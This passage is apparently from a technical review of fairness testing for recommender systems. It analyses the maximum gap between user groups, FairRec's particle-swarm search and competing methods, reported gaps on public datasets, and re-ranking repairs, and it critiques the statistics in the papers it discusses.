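Multiplying every per-user score by a positive constant multiplies the maximum gap by the same constant. FairRec states an item's popularity as a percentage, and exhaustive enumeration (computing the score of every group) gives a maximum gap in URP, the popularity metric, of 0.0601 percentage points for Google's Wide & Deep model on MovieLens. As a fraction, the same gap is 0.000601. The model's gap in diversity is 0.1786, which is about three times the first number and three hundred times the second, so neither ratio shows how unfair the model is in diversity relative to popularity.

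The three accuracy scores all run from 0 to 1, but their gaps are not comparable either, because the same drop in an item's position lowers MRR far more than AUC.

A tester can still compare two recommenders on one score if the users, candidates and groups are the same, but their order may change with a different score. On MovieLens, Guo and colleagues found that, of their four networks, DeepFM had the smallest maximum gap in AUC but the largest in MRR.

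### Splitting groups cannot lower the gap

Suppose a tester groups users by gender and age, then adds occupation. Each existing group splits into subgroups, and the maximum gap either rises or stays the same.

To see why, recall that a group's score $m(G)$ is the average of its subgroups' scores, weighted by their sizes. It therefore cannot be above the highest subgroup score or below the lowest. Now let $B$ be the best-scoring group before the split and $W$ the worst-scoring. Some subgroup $B^*$ of $B$ scores at least $m(B)$, and some subgroup $W^*$ of $W$ scores at most $m(W)$. Therefore

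$$\mathrm{UF}_{\text{after}} \;\ge\; m(B^*) - m(W^*) \;\ge\; m(B) - m(W) \;=\; \mathrm{UF}_{\text{before}}$$

Galhotra and colleagues prove this for yes-or-no software. Themis uses the result to skip tests, since a program that exceeds a limit on some attributes must also exceed it on any larger set that contains them. In *Intersectional Fairness*, Filippi, Zannone and Koshiyama (2023) prove a slightly broader result for attributes with two values each. With gender, ethnicity and age, there are eight full combinations and six single-attribute groups, such as women or people under 40. The highest and lowest success rates among the six always lie within the range of the eight, even when the two extremes come from different attributes. The proof only needs each group's score to be a weighted average of its subgroups' scores, so it also applies to MRR or diversity.

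In the four-group example, splitting the groups by occupation widens the gap if occupation makes no difference in the other three groups and young women consist, as supposed earlier, of students scoring 0.60 and workers scoring 0.20.

| Attributes in the test | Groups | Highest score | Lowest score | Maximum gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Gender, age | 4 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
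| Gender, age, occupation | 8 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The recommender and its lists are the same in every row.

The proof does not depend on what the attribute means. If the tester added an attribute by tossing a coin for each user, the measured gap still could not fall, and it would usually rise a little because the two halves of a group rarely have exactly the same average. A larger gap after adding an attribute is therefore no evidence that the attribute matters. If attributes are added until each user is a separate group, the maximum gap in MRR is 1 for any recommender that puts one user's held-out item first and leaves another's off the list, which nearly every recommender does.

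### When a size filter breaks the rule

The proof requires the tester to keep every subgroup, but many tests leave out groups with fewer users than some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 100 users and the worst-served group has 150 users with a score of 0.20. A new attribute splits it into two groups of 75, and the test drops both. If the next-lowest score is 0.30, the maximum gap falls by 0.10 although nobody's recommendations have improved.

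Something like this probably happened in FairRec's results. The maximum gap mostly grew as Guo and colleagues added attributes. But on the BlackFriday retail data, adding occupation to five other attributes lowered the gap in AUC from 0.2969 to 0.2473, while raising the gap in MRR from 0.6611 to 0.8154. For every method they compared, they excluded groups with less than "0.001 percent" of the users. Taken literally, that threshold is 0.06 of a user on BlackFriday, so the filter would remove no groups.

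They more likely mean a fraction of 0.001, which is about six users. They also give the thresholds of TestSGD, a rival tool, in percent, and its threshold of 0.01 percent would be less than one user on MovieLens. Yet with that setting TestSGD found an AUC gap of 0.0683 where exhaustive enumeration found 0.2537, so it must have dropped many real groups. If the general filter does remove groups of fewer than six users, adding occupation would push many BlackFriday groups under the threshold, possibly including one with an extreme AUC. Drawing new random candidate items between the two tests could also have contributed.

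### Comparing systems tested on different attributes

Suppose one company reports a maximum gap of 0.02 by gender and another reports 0.25 by gender, age and occupation. We cannot tell from these figures which recommender is fairer, even if both companies used the same users and the same score, because the first company's gap could be far above 0.25 if it were also measured by gender, age and occupation.

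The comparison works in only one direction. If the first recommender had a gap of 0.30 by gender alone, its gap by gender, age and occupation would be at least 0.30, which exceeds the other's 0.25. This holds as long as neither test filters out groups.

The same reasoning applies when one attribute is divided into broader or narrower categories. Rampisela and colleagues leave out minors and people with no stated occupation. For the remaining users, MovieLens's six adult age bands fit inside their three, and its occupations fit inside their two classes, working and non-working. Their 12 groups therefore cannot give a larger gap than the full set of combinations for the same users and scores. The proof does not apply when two sets of groups do not fit inside each other, as when one test uses gender and age and the other uses gender and country, and either gap may then be larger.

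A limit on the maximum gap needs to come with a fixed list of attributes, their categories and any filter on group size. Otherwise a company could pass by testing fewer attributes, because a limit of 0.05 is easier to meet with two attributes than with six.

### The case for the measure

The maximum gap is easy to compute and to explain. A manager who has never heard of NDCG can understand that the best-served group scores 0.40 and the worst-served 0.20. The calculation also identifies the groups at each end, so a developer knows where to start. Guo and colleagues treat these groups as an important part of the test result, along with the gap itself.

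The maximum gap's main advantage is that it does not average away the worst case. Suppose 98 of 100 equally large groups score 0.30, one scores 0.40 and one scores 0.10. The average distance from the mean is about 0.004, which looks negligible, while the maximum gap is 0.30. Perera and colleagues make this argument for their own measure, objecting that an earlier one smooths out extreme errors by averaging over pairs of people. Those errors matter in an emergency department, where a patient who sees a greatly exaggerated waiting time may put off treatment.

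If the maximum gap over all 294 MovieLens combinations were 0.05, with no groups left out, it would follow from the splitting result that women and men differ by at most 0.05, and so do any two age bands or any two occupations. Foulds and colleagues want a definition of fairness to cover several attributes at once and to protect every combination of their values, each single attribute, and small minorities. The maximum gap meets all four requirements when the tester applies no size filter.

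However, Perera and colleagues' argument applies only partly to the maximum gap. They look for the largest difference between two people, whereas the maximum gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group averages.

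## Methods for finding the best-served and worst-served groups

To compute the maximum gap, a tester has to find the groups with the highest and lowest scores. Guo and colleagues treat this as a search problem. They expect it to be hard because a platform may record dozens of sensitive attributes, which can form millions of combinations, most with few or no users. Platforms also retrain their recommenders often, sometimes daily, so they need a test quick enough to repeat.

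Fairness testing often uses search methods. The tester chooses a number to maximise, and an algorithm tries some inputs, keeps the promising ones and varies them. Most of the tools that Mamman and colleagues reviewed look for unfairness to individuals. They test invented people, and they have to search because there are too many possible people to try them all. FairRec applies the same approach to a finite list of user groups.

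### The test set-up

Guo and colleagues compared three methods on the four datasets described earlier, which allow between 294 groups (MovieLens) and 53,058 (LFM360K). On each dataset they trained four networks that predict clicks:

- Wide & Deep is Google's design from the Play store.
- DeepFM replaces the hand-made crossed features of Wide & Deep with a factorization machine, a component that learns how pairs of features interact.
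- DCN, the Deep & Cross Network, passes the features through special layers that multiply them together.
- FGCNN uses a convolutional network, a type best known from image recognition, to generate new features from the existing ones.

The four networks were about equally accurate. On MovieLens, for instance, their overall AUC ranged from 0.914 to 0.921.

Ranking 50 candidates for every user takes about 300,000 predictions for MovieLens and 13 million for LFM360K. All published results are averages over five runs on a server with two GTX 1080 Ti graphics cards, which were released in 2017.

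### Themis: computing every group

The simplest method is exhaustive enumeration. Guo and colleagues call this baseline Themis, after the tool by Galhotra and colleagues, but the two programs have little in common.

The original Themis needs no log of real people because it generates test cases from the tester's description of valid inputs, such as the ages and incomes a loan program accepts. It measures group discrimination and also causal discrimination, the share of inputs for which changing only the sensitive characteristics changes the output. Galhotra and colleagues report that skipping redundant sets of attributes shrinks its test suites by two to three orders of magnitude. Skipping sets doesn't help a tester who wants the exact gap for one fixed set of attributes.

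The version in FairRec's released code is a reimplementation for recommenders that groups the logged users by their attributes and computes each group's average score. Its result is exact for the given per-user scores and size filter, so Guo and colleagues use it as the reference. They define the "testing accuracy" of any other method as the largest gap it finds divided by the gap that enumeration finds.

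### TestSGD: dropping small groups first

TestSGD was also first built for classifiers. It generates readable rules that each split the population into two groups, then estimates how differently the model being tested treats them. According to Mamman and colleagues, it enlarges its sample by making small, uniform changes to randomly chosen inputs.

Guo and colleagues kept only the size filter. Their version removes every group that holds less than a share $\theta$ of all users, then enumerates the rest. They set $\theta$ to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.002, depending on the dataset. If these values are fractions, a MovieLens group needs about 60 users to pass at 0.01 and about 30 at 0.005. At most $1/\theta$ groups can each hold at least a share $\theta$ of the users, so no more than 100 groups survive at 0.01, however many combinations there are.

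The filter removes the groups whose averages are most likely to be extreme. Even with the filter set to 0.005, TestSGD found only 34% of the exact AUC gap for Wide & Deep on MovieLens. This counts as poor testing accuracy, but a tester may have good reason to ignore groups of 20 people, since chance alone can make their averages extreme.

### FairRec's two swarms

FairRec uses particle swarm optimisation, a search method from 1995 that imitates a flock of birds. Each particle stands for one group, and the group's attribute values are its coordinates. In Guo and colleagues' example, male doctors aged 30 are the point $(0, 30, 9)$, where 0 means male and 9 means doctor. In each round every particle moves to a new point. The algorithm records the best group each particle has visited and the best group visited by any particle in the swarm. FairRec runs two swarms at once, one looking for the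 highest group score and one for the lowest.

FairRec draws each particle's starting attribute values with probabilities that match how common those values are in the population. If there are four women and six men, a particle starts among the women with probability 0.4. Starting particles uniformly at random would place many of them in empty groups, since at least a third of the attribute combinations in BlackFriday contain no users. The published algorithm draws each attribute separately, so it can still produce an empty combination, such as retired teenagers, but less often.

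**Movement.** In round $t$, particle $i$ at position $P_i$ gets a velocity and moves by that amount:

$$V_i^{t+1} = \alpha\,|C^t - P_i^t|\,\varphi_i + c_1 r_1 (\mathrm{Pbest}_i^t - P_i^t) + c_2 r_2 (\mathrm{Gbest}^t - P_i^t)$$

$$P_i^{t+1} = P_i^t + V_i^{t+1}$$

The first term adds random movement, which helps a particle leave a group that beats its neighbours but is not the best overall. In this term, $\varphi_i$ is a random number from the standard normal distribution and $\alpha$ is 0.09. Guo and colleagues do not define $C$, but in related versions of the algorithm it is the average of the particles' best positions. The second term pulls the particle towards its own best group, $\mathrm{Pbest}_i$, and the third towards the best group the whole search has found so far, $\mathrm{Gbest}$. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ are both 2, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are random numbers between 0 and 1.

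Suppose a particle is in the second of the seven MovieLens age bands. Its own best group is in band 3, the overall best is in band 5, and $C$ is 4. With $\varphi = 0.5$, $r_1 = 0.25$ and $r_2 = 0.2$, the velocity along the age coordinate is

$$0.09 \times 2 \times 0.5 + 2 \times 0.25 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.2 \times 3 = 1.79$$

The particle moves to 3.79, which rounds to the fourth band. The gender and occupation coordinates move in the same way. The paper doesn't describe this rounding, but a group needs whole-number coordinates, so the software must do something like it.

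FairRec keeps group scores in InfoBase, a store that both swarms share. When a particle reaches a group, FairRec computes the group's score only if InfoBase does not already hold it. After the last round, the maximum gap is the difference between the highest and lowest stored scores. As printed, the algorithm empties InfoBase at the start of every round, which would leave only the groups from the last round. According to the accompanying text, the best positions come from the whole search history, so the line that empties the store is probably a mistake.

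Particle swarm search works best when neighbouring points have similar scores. That is plausible for age, because people in adjacent bands are often alike. But the numbers for occupations and countries are arbitrary labels, so occupation 10 need not resemble occupation 9, and a particle that moves halfway between two badly served occupations lands on an unrelated third one. For these attributes, the starting points may matter more than the velocity formula.

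One experiment fits this suspicion. Guo and colleagues compared FairRec with an ordinary particle swarm without their changes. On LFM360K, where nationality has by far the most values, FairRec found gaps that were 103% larger on average. On the other three datasets, they were 5% to 22% larger. The changes added about 11% to the running time. The comparison tested all the changes together, so it does not isolate the effect of the starting points.

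The search's workload depends on the number of particles and rounds. For large problems, Guo and colleagues suggest particles equal to 0.2–0.5% of the possible groups and 15 to 20 rounds. On LFM360K, 265 particles per swarm and 20 rounds give 10,600 visits across the two swarms, a fifth of the 53,058 possible groups. For datasets with up to 1,000 groups, they suggest 10–20% and 5 to 10 rounds, and in the notes published with their code they recommend at least 50 particles. On MovieLens, which has only 294 groups, the top of this range gives 59 particles per swarm and 1,180 visits, so without the shared store FairRec would do more work than enumeration.

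### Accuracy and running time

The table shows the results for Wide & Deep. The percentages are shares of the exact MRR gap. TestSGD's threshold is 0.005 for the first two datasets and 0.002 for the other two.

| Dataset | Enumeration: time | TestSGD: share of gap | TestSGD: time | FairRec: share of gap | FairRec: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 141 s | 46% | 83 s | 96% | 87 s |
| LFM360K | 16,276 s | 84% | 2,806 s | 99.7% | 2,121 s |
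| BlackFriday | 174 s | 58% | 101 s | 89% | 79 s |
| Amazon | 1,270 s | 100% | 1,584 s | 92% | 784 s |

Averaged over all five metrics and four networks, FairRec's accuracy was 95.3% on MovieLens, 97.4% on LFM360K, 92.4% on BlackFriday and 92.8% on Amazon. Guo and colleagues summarise this as about 95% accuracy in a half to an eighth of the time enumeration takes. The eighth comes from LFM360K, where enumeration took four and a half hours. FairRec saved less time on MovieLens, where it took 58% to 85% as long as enumeration.

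In individual results, FairRec's gap was as low as 83% of the exact gap found by enumeration, which is enough to change the conclusion of a test. On BlackFriday, enumeration gives DeepFM the largest AUC gap of the four networks (0.2823), but FairRec gives it the smallest (0.2352). A developer who used FairRec to choose the network with the smallest gap would pick the one with the largest exact gap. FairRec's gap is a lower bound on the exact gap because its search can only miss extreme groups, and a tester who hasn't run the enumeration doesn't know how far below the exact gap it is.

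The running times also depend on how efficiently the programs are written. On Amazon, TestSGD at 0.002 was slower than enumeration for all four networks, although it evaluates only a subset of the groups that enumeration does.

Guo and colleagues also gave every method the same limited time, 0.005 seconds for each user and each possible group, or about 32 seconds for MovieLens and 26 minutes for LFM360K. Enumeration cannot finish in that time, so it effectively tries groups at random. Across the 20 combinations of five metrics and four networks, FairRec found the largest gap in 19 on LFM360K, 16 on BlackFriday and 14 on MovieLens. On Amazon it did so in only 10, with one tie, although the 884-second limit was longer than its normal running time there.

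### FairAS and the groups just above the worst

FairAS, the later tool by Wu and colleagues, searches for the most disadvantaged groups and also for "suboptimal disadvantaged groups", which are badly served but not the worst served. The team argues that repairing only the worst-served group leaves other badly served groups exposed to a feedback effect. A recommender learns from clicks on its own lists, so a group that gets poor lists may click less and leave the next version of the model with less data to learn from.

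Wang and colleagues report the average score of the worst-served quarter of their user-genre groups because the score of the single worst group may be unstable.

FairRec can also list as many disadvantaged groups as the tester asks for. But the list can contain only groups that a particle visited, and both swarms move toward the extremes, so it may omit a group such as the fourth-worst.

FairAS replaces the swarms with adaptive sampling, in which the results so far determine where to sample next. A tester might score a broad selection of groups first and then favour groups that share attribute values with the badly served ones. Wu and colleagues cite two such methods from software testing, Baital and LS-Sampling, which were designed for programs with so many settings that nobody can test every configuration. Both choose a small set of configurations in which every combination of, say, two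 settings occurs at least once.

The same idea could work for user groups. MovieLens has 147 pairs of an age band and an occupation ($7 \times 21$), and each group contains exactly one such pair, so a sample of 147 groups, half of the total, can cover every pair of attribute values. BlackFriday also needs at least 147 groups, but it has 8,820 in total. Such a sample would reveal that young doctors are badly served in general, but it could miss a problem that affects only young female doctors.

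Wu and colleagues tested FairAS on four recommenders and six datasets. They report that it was on average 19.2% better than FairRec at identifying the most disadvantaged groups and took 43.07% less time. Repairs that also used the additional groups improved fairness by 70.27% more than FairRec's did. The last figure is relative, so if FairRec's repairs lowered a gap by 0.10, these would lower it by about 0.17.

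### How a 19.2% gain fits with 95% accuracy

The FairAS and FairRec results appear to conflict. If FairRec finds 95% of the exact gap, a perfect method could find a gap only about 5% larger ($1/0.95 \approx 1.05$). Based on FairRec's average accuracy on each dataset, a perfect method could improve on it by about 5.0% on MovieLens, 2.7% on LFM360K, 8.2% on BlackFriday and 7.7% on Amazon.

The extra datasets could account for some of the difference. Wu and colleagues cite the sources of FairRec's four datasets and of two other collections, so these are probably the six datasets they used. To bring the average up to 19.2%, FairAS would have to beat FairRec by about 46% on each of the two new ones. FairRec would then be finding at most 69% of the exact gap there. That would be far below any of its published averages, though a search method may do badly on data it wasn't tuned for.

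A simpler explanation is that the two percentages measure different things. FairRec's accuracy is based on the gap between two groups, whereas the 19.2% is for "identifying the most disadvantaged groups", which suggests a comparison of the worst-served groups' scores alone. Suppose the best-served group scores 0.60 and the worst-served 0.10, for an exact gap of 0.50. If FairRec finds the best-served group but stops at another one that scores 0.125, its gap is 0.475, or 95% of the exact value. A method that finds the group at 0.10 has found a score 20% lower, so both papers could be right about the same search.

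FairRec's result depends on the number of particles and rounds, the random draws and the size filter, and differences in any of these between the two papers may also have contributed. A test that allows smaller groups includes more extreme scores that FairRec could miss.

### Whether the search is necessary

Guo and colleagues do not consider a simpler method that follows from their own definitions. Each user belongs to exactly one intersectional group, so a tester can get every group score from a single pass through the users:

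1. Run the recommender once for each user and store the per-user score.
2. Go through the users. For each one, read the attribute values, add the score to that group's total and add 1 to its count.
3. Divide each total by its count, drop the groups that are too small, and take the highest and lowest averages.

On LFM360K, the second step takes 260,000 additions. The number of possible groups hardly matters, because a group gets a total only when its first member appears. Even if the attributes allow a billion combinations, 260,000 listeners produce at most 260,000 totals. FairRec's code already depends on pandas, a standard Python library for tables, which can do the second and third steps in a single command. For a table of this size, that command should take less than a second on an ordinary computer.

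The result is exact for the stored scores and includes every group. A tester only needs to sort the list to find the ten worst-served groups, or all groups below some score, and this would also serve FairAS's purpose. If the tester also adds up the squared scores in the same pass, they can calculate how much scores vary within each group, which helps later in judging whether a difference is due to chance.

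The size filter that Guo and colleagues applied to every method further weakens the case for a search if its threshold is a thousandth of the users, as seems most likely. No more than 1,000 groups can be that large, so at most 1,000 of the 53,058 possible groups in LFM360K could affect the result. The reported gaps support this reading. If groups of three listeners had counted, some would have scored close to 1 and others 0, but the exact MRR gap for Wide & Deep was only 0.2049. The filter also weakens the case for a search because a program has to count each group's members to apply it, and could add up their scores at the same time.

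The most likely explanation for enumeration taking four and a half hours is that the program handled the groups one at a time. If it finds each group's members by going through the whole user table, it checks $53{,}058 \times 260{,}000$ rows, or almost 14 billion, when one pass over the 260,000 rows would be enough. FairRec's algorithm likewise computes a group's score when a particle first reaches the group. The notes that Guo and colleagues published with the code also suggest this, since they instruct users to add a new metric by changing a function called `get_score()` inside the search program.

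The growth in running time also suggests this. In a test with DCN, Guo and colleagues increased the number of users from 20,000 to 100,000 and the number of groups from 10,000 to 40,000. Enumeration then took 9,768 seconds instead of 756, about 13 times as long. They call this growth exponential, but it is slower than the twentyfold growth in the number of users multiplied by the number of groups. A single pass should have taken about five times as long, in line with the number of users. FairRec took 114 seconds in the smaller test and 1,242 in the larger, or 15% and 13% of the time for enumeration.

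Judging from the published algorithms and times, FairRec's advantage in these experiments therefore seems to be over a slow form of enumeration. Confirming this would require timing a single pass on the same data and hardware.

### Where a search still saves work

The first step of the single pass, scoring every user, takes most of the computation. A search can avoid some of it by scoring only the users in the groups it visits, but this saves little time on FairRec's datasets. If a network makes 100,000 predictions a second, the 13 million predictions for LFM360K take just over two minutes. The same test on a platform with 100 million users needs five billion predictions, which take about 14 hours. FairRec's search also skips a smaller share of users than of groups, because its particles start in the most common attribute combinations, where most of the users are.

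The saving matters more when the recommender is slow. Some recommenders now use a language model to write each list, and at one second per list, 260,000 users would take three days. The saving also matters to an outside auditor who can send a platform only a limited number of requests. In these cases the tester could also score a random sample of users from each group, which is simpler than a search but makes every group average noisier. Adaptive sampling like FairAS's could direct a limited number of requests to the groups that look worst.

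Groups can also overlap. In the wider family that Yang and colleagues define, for example, all women, all doctors and all female doctors each count as a group. On BlackFriday, with six attributes, there are 38,016 groups and each user belongs to 64 of them. A single pass over the users still works, with 64 additions per user and fewer than 400,000 in total. But the number of groups per user doubles with each added attribute, so with 30 attributes each user would belong to more than a billion groups.

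The number of groups grows even faster when they are defined by rules, such as "under 35, and either a student or living in a large city". TestSGD was built for rules of this kind, which define groups close to those Kearns and colleagues had in mind when they introduced fairness gerrymandering. They proved that checking all the groups in such a family can be as hard as a learning problem with no known efficient general method. For these groups, a tester does need a search, and should expect it to miss some of the worst-served ones.

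## How large the reported gaps are and what reduces them

Researchers first compared users one attribute at a time. In *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?*, Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues (2018) measured recommendation accuracy by age and by gender on two datasets from different domains, and found differences in both datasets. Larger groups sometimes received more accurate recommendations, but not always, so a small group is not necessarily badly served.

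A later study, *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (2021), repeated and extended this work on film data from MovieLens and music data from Last.FM. It used matrix factorisation, an older method that represents each user and item as a short vector and predicts a preference from how well the two match. Recommendation quality was lower for older users than for younger ones, and lower for women than for men. But the strongest predictors of quality were how much people used the service and how popular their chosen items were. If women in such data rate fewer films than men, part of the gender gap may come from usage. The study examined each attribute separately, so it could not detect a disadvantage that affects only older women, for example.

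### Adding attributes

Guo and colleagues measured how the maximum gap changes as sensitive attributes are combined. The table gives the exact gaps for Wide & Deep, a recommender model from Google.

| Dataset | Attributes | Possible groups | AUC gap | MRR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | gender | 2 | 0.0021 | 0.0163 |
| MovieLens | gender, age | 14 | 0.0324 | 0.0998 |
| MovieLens | gender, age, occupation | 294 | 0.2537 | 0.4819 |
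| BlackFriday | gender | 2 | 0.0096 | 0.0345 |
| BlackFriday | the above and age | 14 | 0.0456 | 0.1086 |
| BlackFriday | the above and city category | 42 | 0.0670 | 0.1864 |
| BlackFriday | the above and years in current city | 210 | 0.2019 | 0.6136 |
| BlackFriday | the above and marital status | 420 | 0.2969 | 0.6611 |
| BlackFriday | the above and occupation | 8,820 | 0.2473 | 0.8154 |

If AUC is computed over all 50 candidates, moving a held-out film one place in the ranking changes it by 1/49, or about 0.02. By that conversion, the held-out films of women and men on MovieLens ranked a tenth of a place apart on average. Adding age widens the gap between the best- and worst-served groups to 1.6 places, and adding occupation widens it to 12.4. The worst-served group's films must then have averaged below thirteenth place, since no group can average better than first. The network's overall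 AUC of 0.914 corresponds to about fifth place.

Splitting groups cannot lower the maximum gap, so these increases are partly guaranteed, and chance differences in small groups add to them. On BlackFriday, the MRR gap more than triples when Guo and colleagues add years in the current city as a sensitive attribute. That step also cuts the average number of users per possible group from 140 to 28. The gaps alone do not show whether length of residence affects the recommendations or the gap grew because the groups became smaller.

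The AUC gap falls in the last row, probably because the size filter removed groups with less than a thousandth of the users, which here means fewer than six shoppers. With 5,889 shoppers, at most 981 of the 8,820 possible groups could meet this minimum.

Their largest gap is consistent with groups of this size. FGCNN, the network that generates its own features, has an MRR gap of 0.8472 on BlackFriday. Two groups of six would produce exactly this figure if five people in one group had their held-out product in first place and the sixth in third, while in the other group one person had it in fourth place and five had it off the list:

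$$\frac{5 + 1/3}{6} - \frac{1/4}{6} = 0.8472$$

Other groups could give the same number, but the example shows that a dozen people are enough to produce a gap this large.

### The data matter more than the network

For each dataset, the table gives the range of exact gaps across the four networks and the smallest group that a filter of one thousandth would allow.

| Dataset | Users | Smallest group allowed | AUC gap | MRR gap |
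|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 6,040 | 7 | 0.234–0.266 | 0.482–0.623 |
| BlackFriday | 5,889 | 6 | 0.244–0.282 | 0.701–0.847 |
| Amazon | 175,878 | 176 | 0.071–0.077 | 0.122–0.130 |
| LFM360K | 260,000 | 260 | 0.063–0.071 | 0.205–0.217 |

Switching datasets changes the MRR gap by up to 0.7, while switching networks changes it by at most 0.15 on any one dataset and by only about 0.01 on Amazon and LFM360K. The gaps are large on the two small datasets, where a group can consist of only a few people. Films and retail may be harder to recommend evenly than music and electronics, but the effects of subject matter and group size can't be separated in this comparison.

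### The choice of score changes the verdict

These are the exact gaps on MovieLens with all three attributes.

| Network | AUC | MRR | NDCG | Diversity | Popularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide & Deep | 0.2537 | 0.4819 | 0.1719 | 0.1786 | 0.0601 |
| DeepFM | 0.2341 | 0.6226 | 0.2009 | 0.1767 | 0.0623 |
| DCN | 0.2514 | 0.5185 | 0.1768 | 0.1528 | 0.0637 |
| FGCNN | 0.2662 | 0.5874 | 0.2067 | 0.1346 | 0.0650 |

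DeepFM is the fairest of the four by AUC and the least fair by MRR, although both scores measure accuracy. AUC weights every place in the ranking equally, while MRR gives no credit for films ranked below fifth. If one group's held-out films always come first and another's always come sixth, the AUC gap is 0.10 but the MRR gap is 1. If the films come sixth for one group and thirtieth for the other, the AUC gap is 0.49 and the MRR gap is 0. MRR is closer to what users experience because they see only five films.

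Guo and colleagues conclude that FGCNN has the most serious fairness problems in most cases. It has the largest exact gap in 11 of the 20 combinations of dataset and score, and ties for the largest in one more. They suggest that its complex way of combining features makes it sensitive to individual details, but do not test this.

They also infer too much from Wide & Deep's diversity gap of 0.1786, the largest of the four, when they conclude that this network gives users the least diverse recommendations. The gap measures how far apart the groups are, so a network could have a large gap and still give every group more varied lists than the other three do.

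The same team reports a negative correlation across networks between the AUC gap and the MRR gap on all four datasets, which would mean that choosing a network to reduce one gap tends to increase the other. But each correlation is calculated from only four networks, and with four points a correlation has to exceed 0.95 in size to pass the usual 5% significance test. The published exact gaps give correlations of −0.34 on MovieLens, +0.49 on LFM360K, −0.97 on BlackFriday and −0.08 on Amazon. Only BlackFriday passes the test, and LFM360K has the opposite sign to the one reported. The gaps that FairRec's search found give −0.22 on LFM360K but +0.05 on MovieLens. The team's other conclusion, that no network was the fairest on every score, is safer.

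### Newer and deployed recommenders

Guo and colleagues tested industry-level network designs that leading companies have adopted, but trained their own copies on public data. A company's recommender learns from far more data and chooses from far more items, so its gaps could be quite different.

In *Assessing Unfairness in GNN-Based Recommender Systems*, a 2024 conference paper, Chizari, Tajfar and Moreno-García compared the NDCG of eight recommenders across combined groups such as young men and older women. Four of the recommenders were graph neural networks, which learn from the links between users and items. On the LastFM music data, senior women got the poorest results, which the team links to their small number in the data. On MovieLens, most models treated the groups about equally, but three (NGCF, DGCF and DMF) served one group better. The paper presents these results as bar charts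 and does not test whether the differences exceed chance.

Rampisela and colleagues used measures such as the standard deviation instead of the maximum gap, and also found that fairness worsened as more attributes defined the groups. Most of their results are for recommenders based on language models. They report similar results for two conventional recommenders but omit the figures.

No one seems to have published maximum gaps across combined attributes for a deployed recommender. The closest evidence is *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026), which describes how LinkedIn tests two of its ranking systems for differences by race and ethnicity. One test compares NDCG across groups of people who see the rankings. It covers a single attribute, and the paper shows why combining several would be hard.

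Only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have volunteered their race or ethnicity. For the rest, the company estimates the probability that a member belongs to each of six categories from their surname and location, using census data. It never assigns anyone to one category. Each member instead counts towards every group in proportion to these probabilities:

$$m(j) = \frac{\sum_u p_{uj}\, M(u)}{\sum_u p_{uj}}$$

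Here $p_{uj}$ is the estimated probability that user $u$ belongs to group $j$. Probabilities far from 0 and 1 can make a gap look smaller than it is. Suppose two equally large groups score 0.40 and 0.20, and quality depends only on the group. Each person gets a probability of 0.8 for one group and 0.2 for the other, and these probabilities are correct on average. The weighted averages are then 0.336 and 0.264, so a true gap of 0.20 appears as 0.072. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates can be biased, and LinkedIn uses the survey answers to calibrate its estimates.

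LinkedIn also requires a minimum population for each measurement, partly so that nobody can work out individual members' data by comparing results. Such a rule would exclude the very small groups that FairRec's test allows on MovieLens and BlackFriday.

### Repairing the worst-served groups

Developers can try to reduce a gap by changing the training data, the training objective or the finished lists. Guo and colleagues chose the last option, called re-ranking, because it does not require retraining the network. They reordered the recommendations for users in the 10% of groups with the worst scores, then measured the gap again. They did this separately for MRR, NDCG, diversity and popularity, on MovieLens and Amazon.

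Re-ranking greatly improved the scores of the selected groups. On MovieLens with Wide & Deep, their MRR rose by 88%, and their NDCG rose from 0.0728 to 0.1226. The maximum gaps in MRR fell for every network:

| Network | MovieLens, before | MovieLens, after | Amazon, before | Amazon, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide & Deep | 0.4603 | 0.3805 | 0.1164 | 0.0896 |
| DeepFM | 0.5772 | 0.3959 | 0.1235 | 0.0927 |
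| DCN | 0.5121 | 0.3825 | 0.1157 | 0.0953 |
| FGCNN | 0.5523 | 0.3954 | 0.1219 | 0.1054 |

DeepFM's gap on MovieLens, the largest of the four networks, shrank by 31% to almost the same size as the others. Popularity gaps shrank less, by 10% to 16% on MovieLens and 6% to 10% on Amazon. Only the worst-served groups' lists changed, so the gaps narrowed because those groups' scores improved, and the best-served groups should have kept theirs.

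The gaps reported before the repair come from FairRec's search, which can miss the extreme groups. For DeepFM on MovieLens, the search found a gap of 0.5772, but the exact gap was 0.6226. Guo and colleagues do not say whether the gap of 0.3959 after the repair comes from the search or from enumeration, so the exact gap may also be larger.

Guo and colleagues took their re-ranking method from research on online courses, where it addressed the over-exposure of teachers from some countries. *A Survey on Fairness-aware Recommender Systems* (2023) describes what appears to be the same method, which reorders lists so that each group of course providers receives its expected exposure. Such a method moves items up the list based on who supplies them, but raising a user's MRR requires moving up the item that the user later chose. Guo and colleagues do not explain how they adapted the method to do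 this.

### Choosing the groups and judging the repair on the same data

Guo and colleagues describe only a training set and a test set, which holds one chosen item per user. They pick the worst 10% of groups from test scores and mention no separate data for judging the repair, so they seem to have judged it on the same test items.

This can make a useless repair look good. Take a group whose held-out films the network happened to rank sixth to tenth, so that its MRR is 0. Now shuffle each member's top ten films at random. The held-out film is equally likely to land in any of the ten places, and the group's expected MRR becomes

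$$\frac{1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{5}}{10} \approx 0.23$$

The shuffle used no information about anyone's taste. The score rose because the tester had picked a group whose score on these films could not fall. Shuffling would usually lower the group's score on the next films it chose, since the network's order is better than a random one. FairRec's re-ranking is not a random shuffle, but its measured benefit may include some of this effect.

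Judging the repair on fresh data avoids the problem, but some groups picked for very low scores were merely unlucky and would score higher on new data even without a repair. A tester therefore needs to compare the scores of the original and re-ranked lists on the fresh data. For example, the tester could use each user's second-to-last choice to identify the worst-served groups and the last choice to judge the repair.

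Guo and colleagues also conclude that the repair does little harm to recommendation performance. They report scores for the repaired groups and the maximum gaps, but not overall accuracy after the repair. Because they repaired each score separately, their results do not show whether raising a group's MRR makes its lists less diverse.

The choice of groups also affects the result. Wu and colleagues report that repairs using FairAS, which covered additional badly served groups, improved fairness by 70% more than repairs using FairRec.

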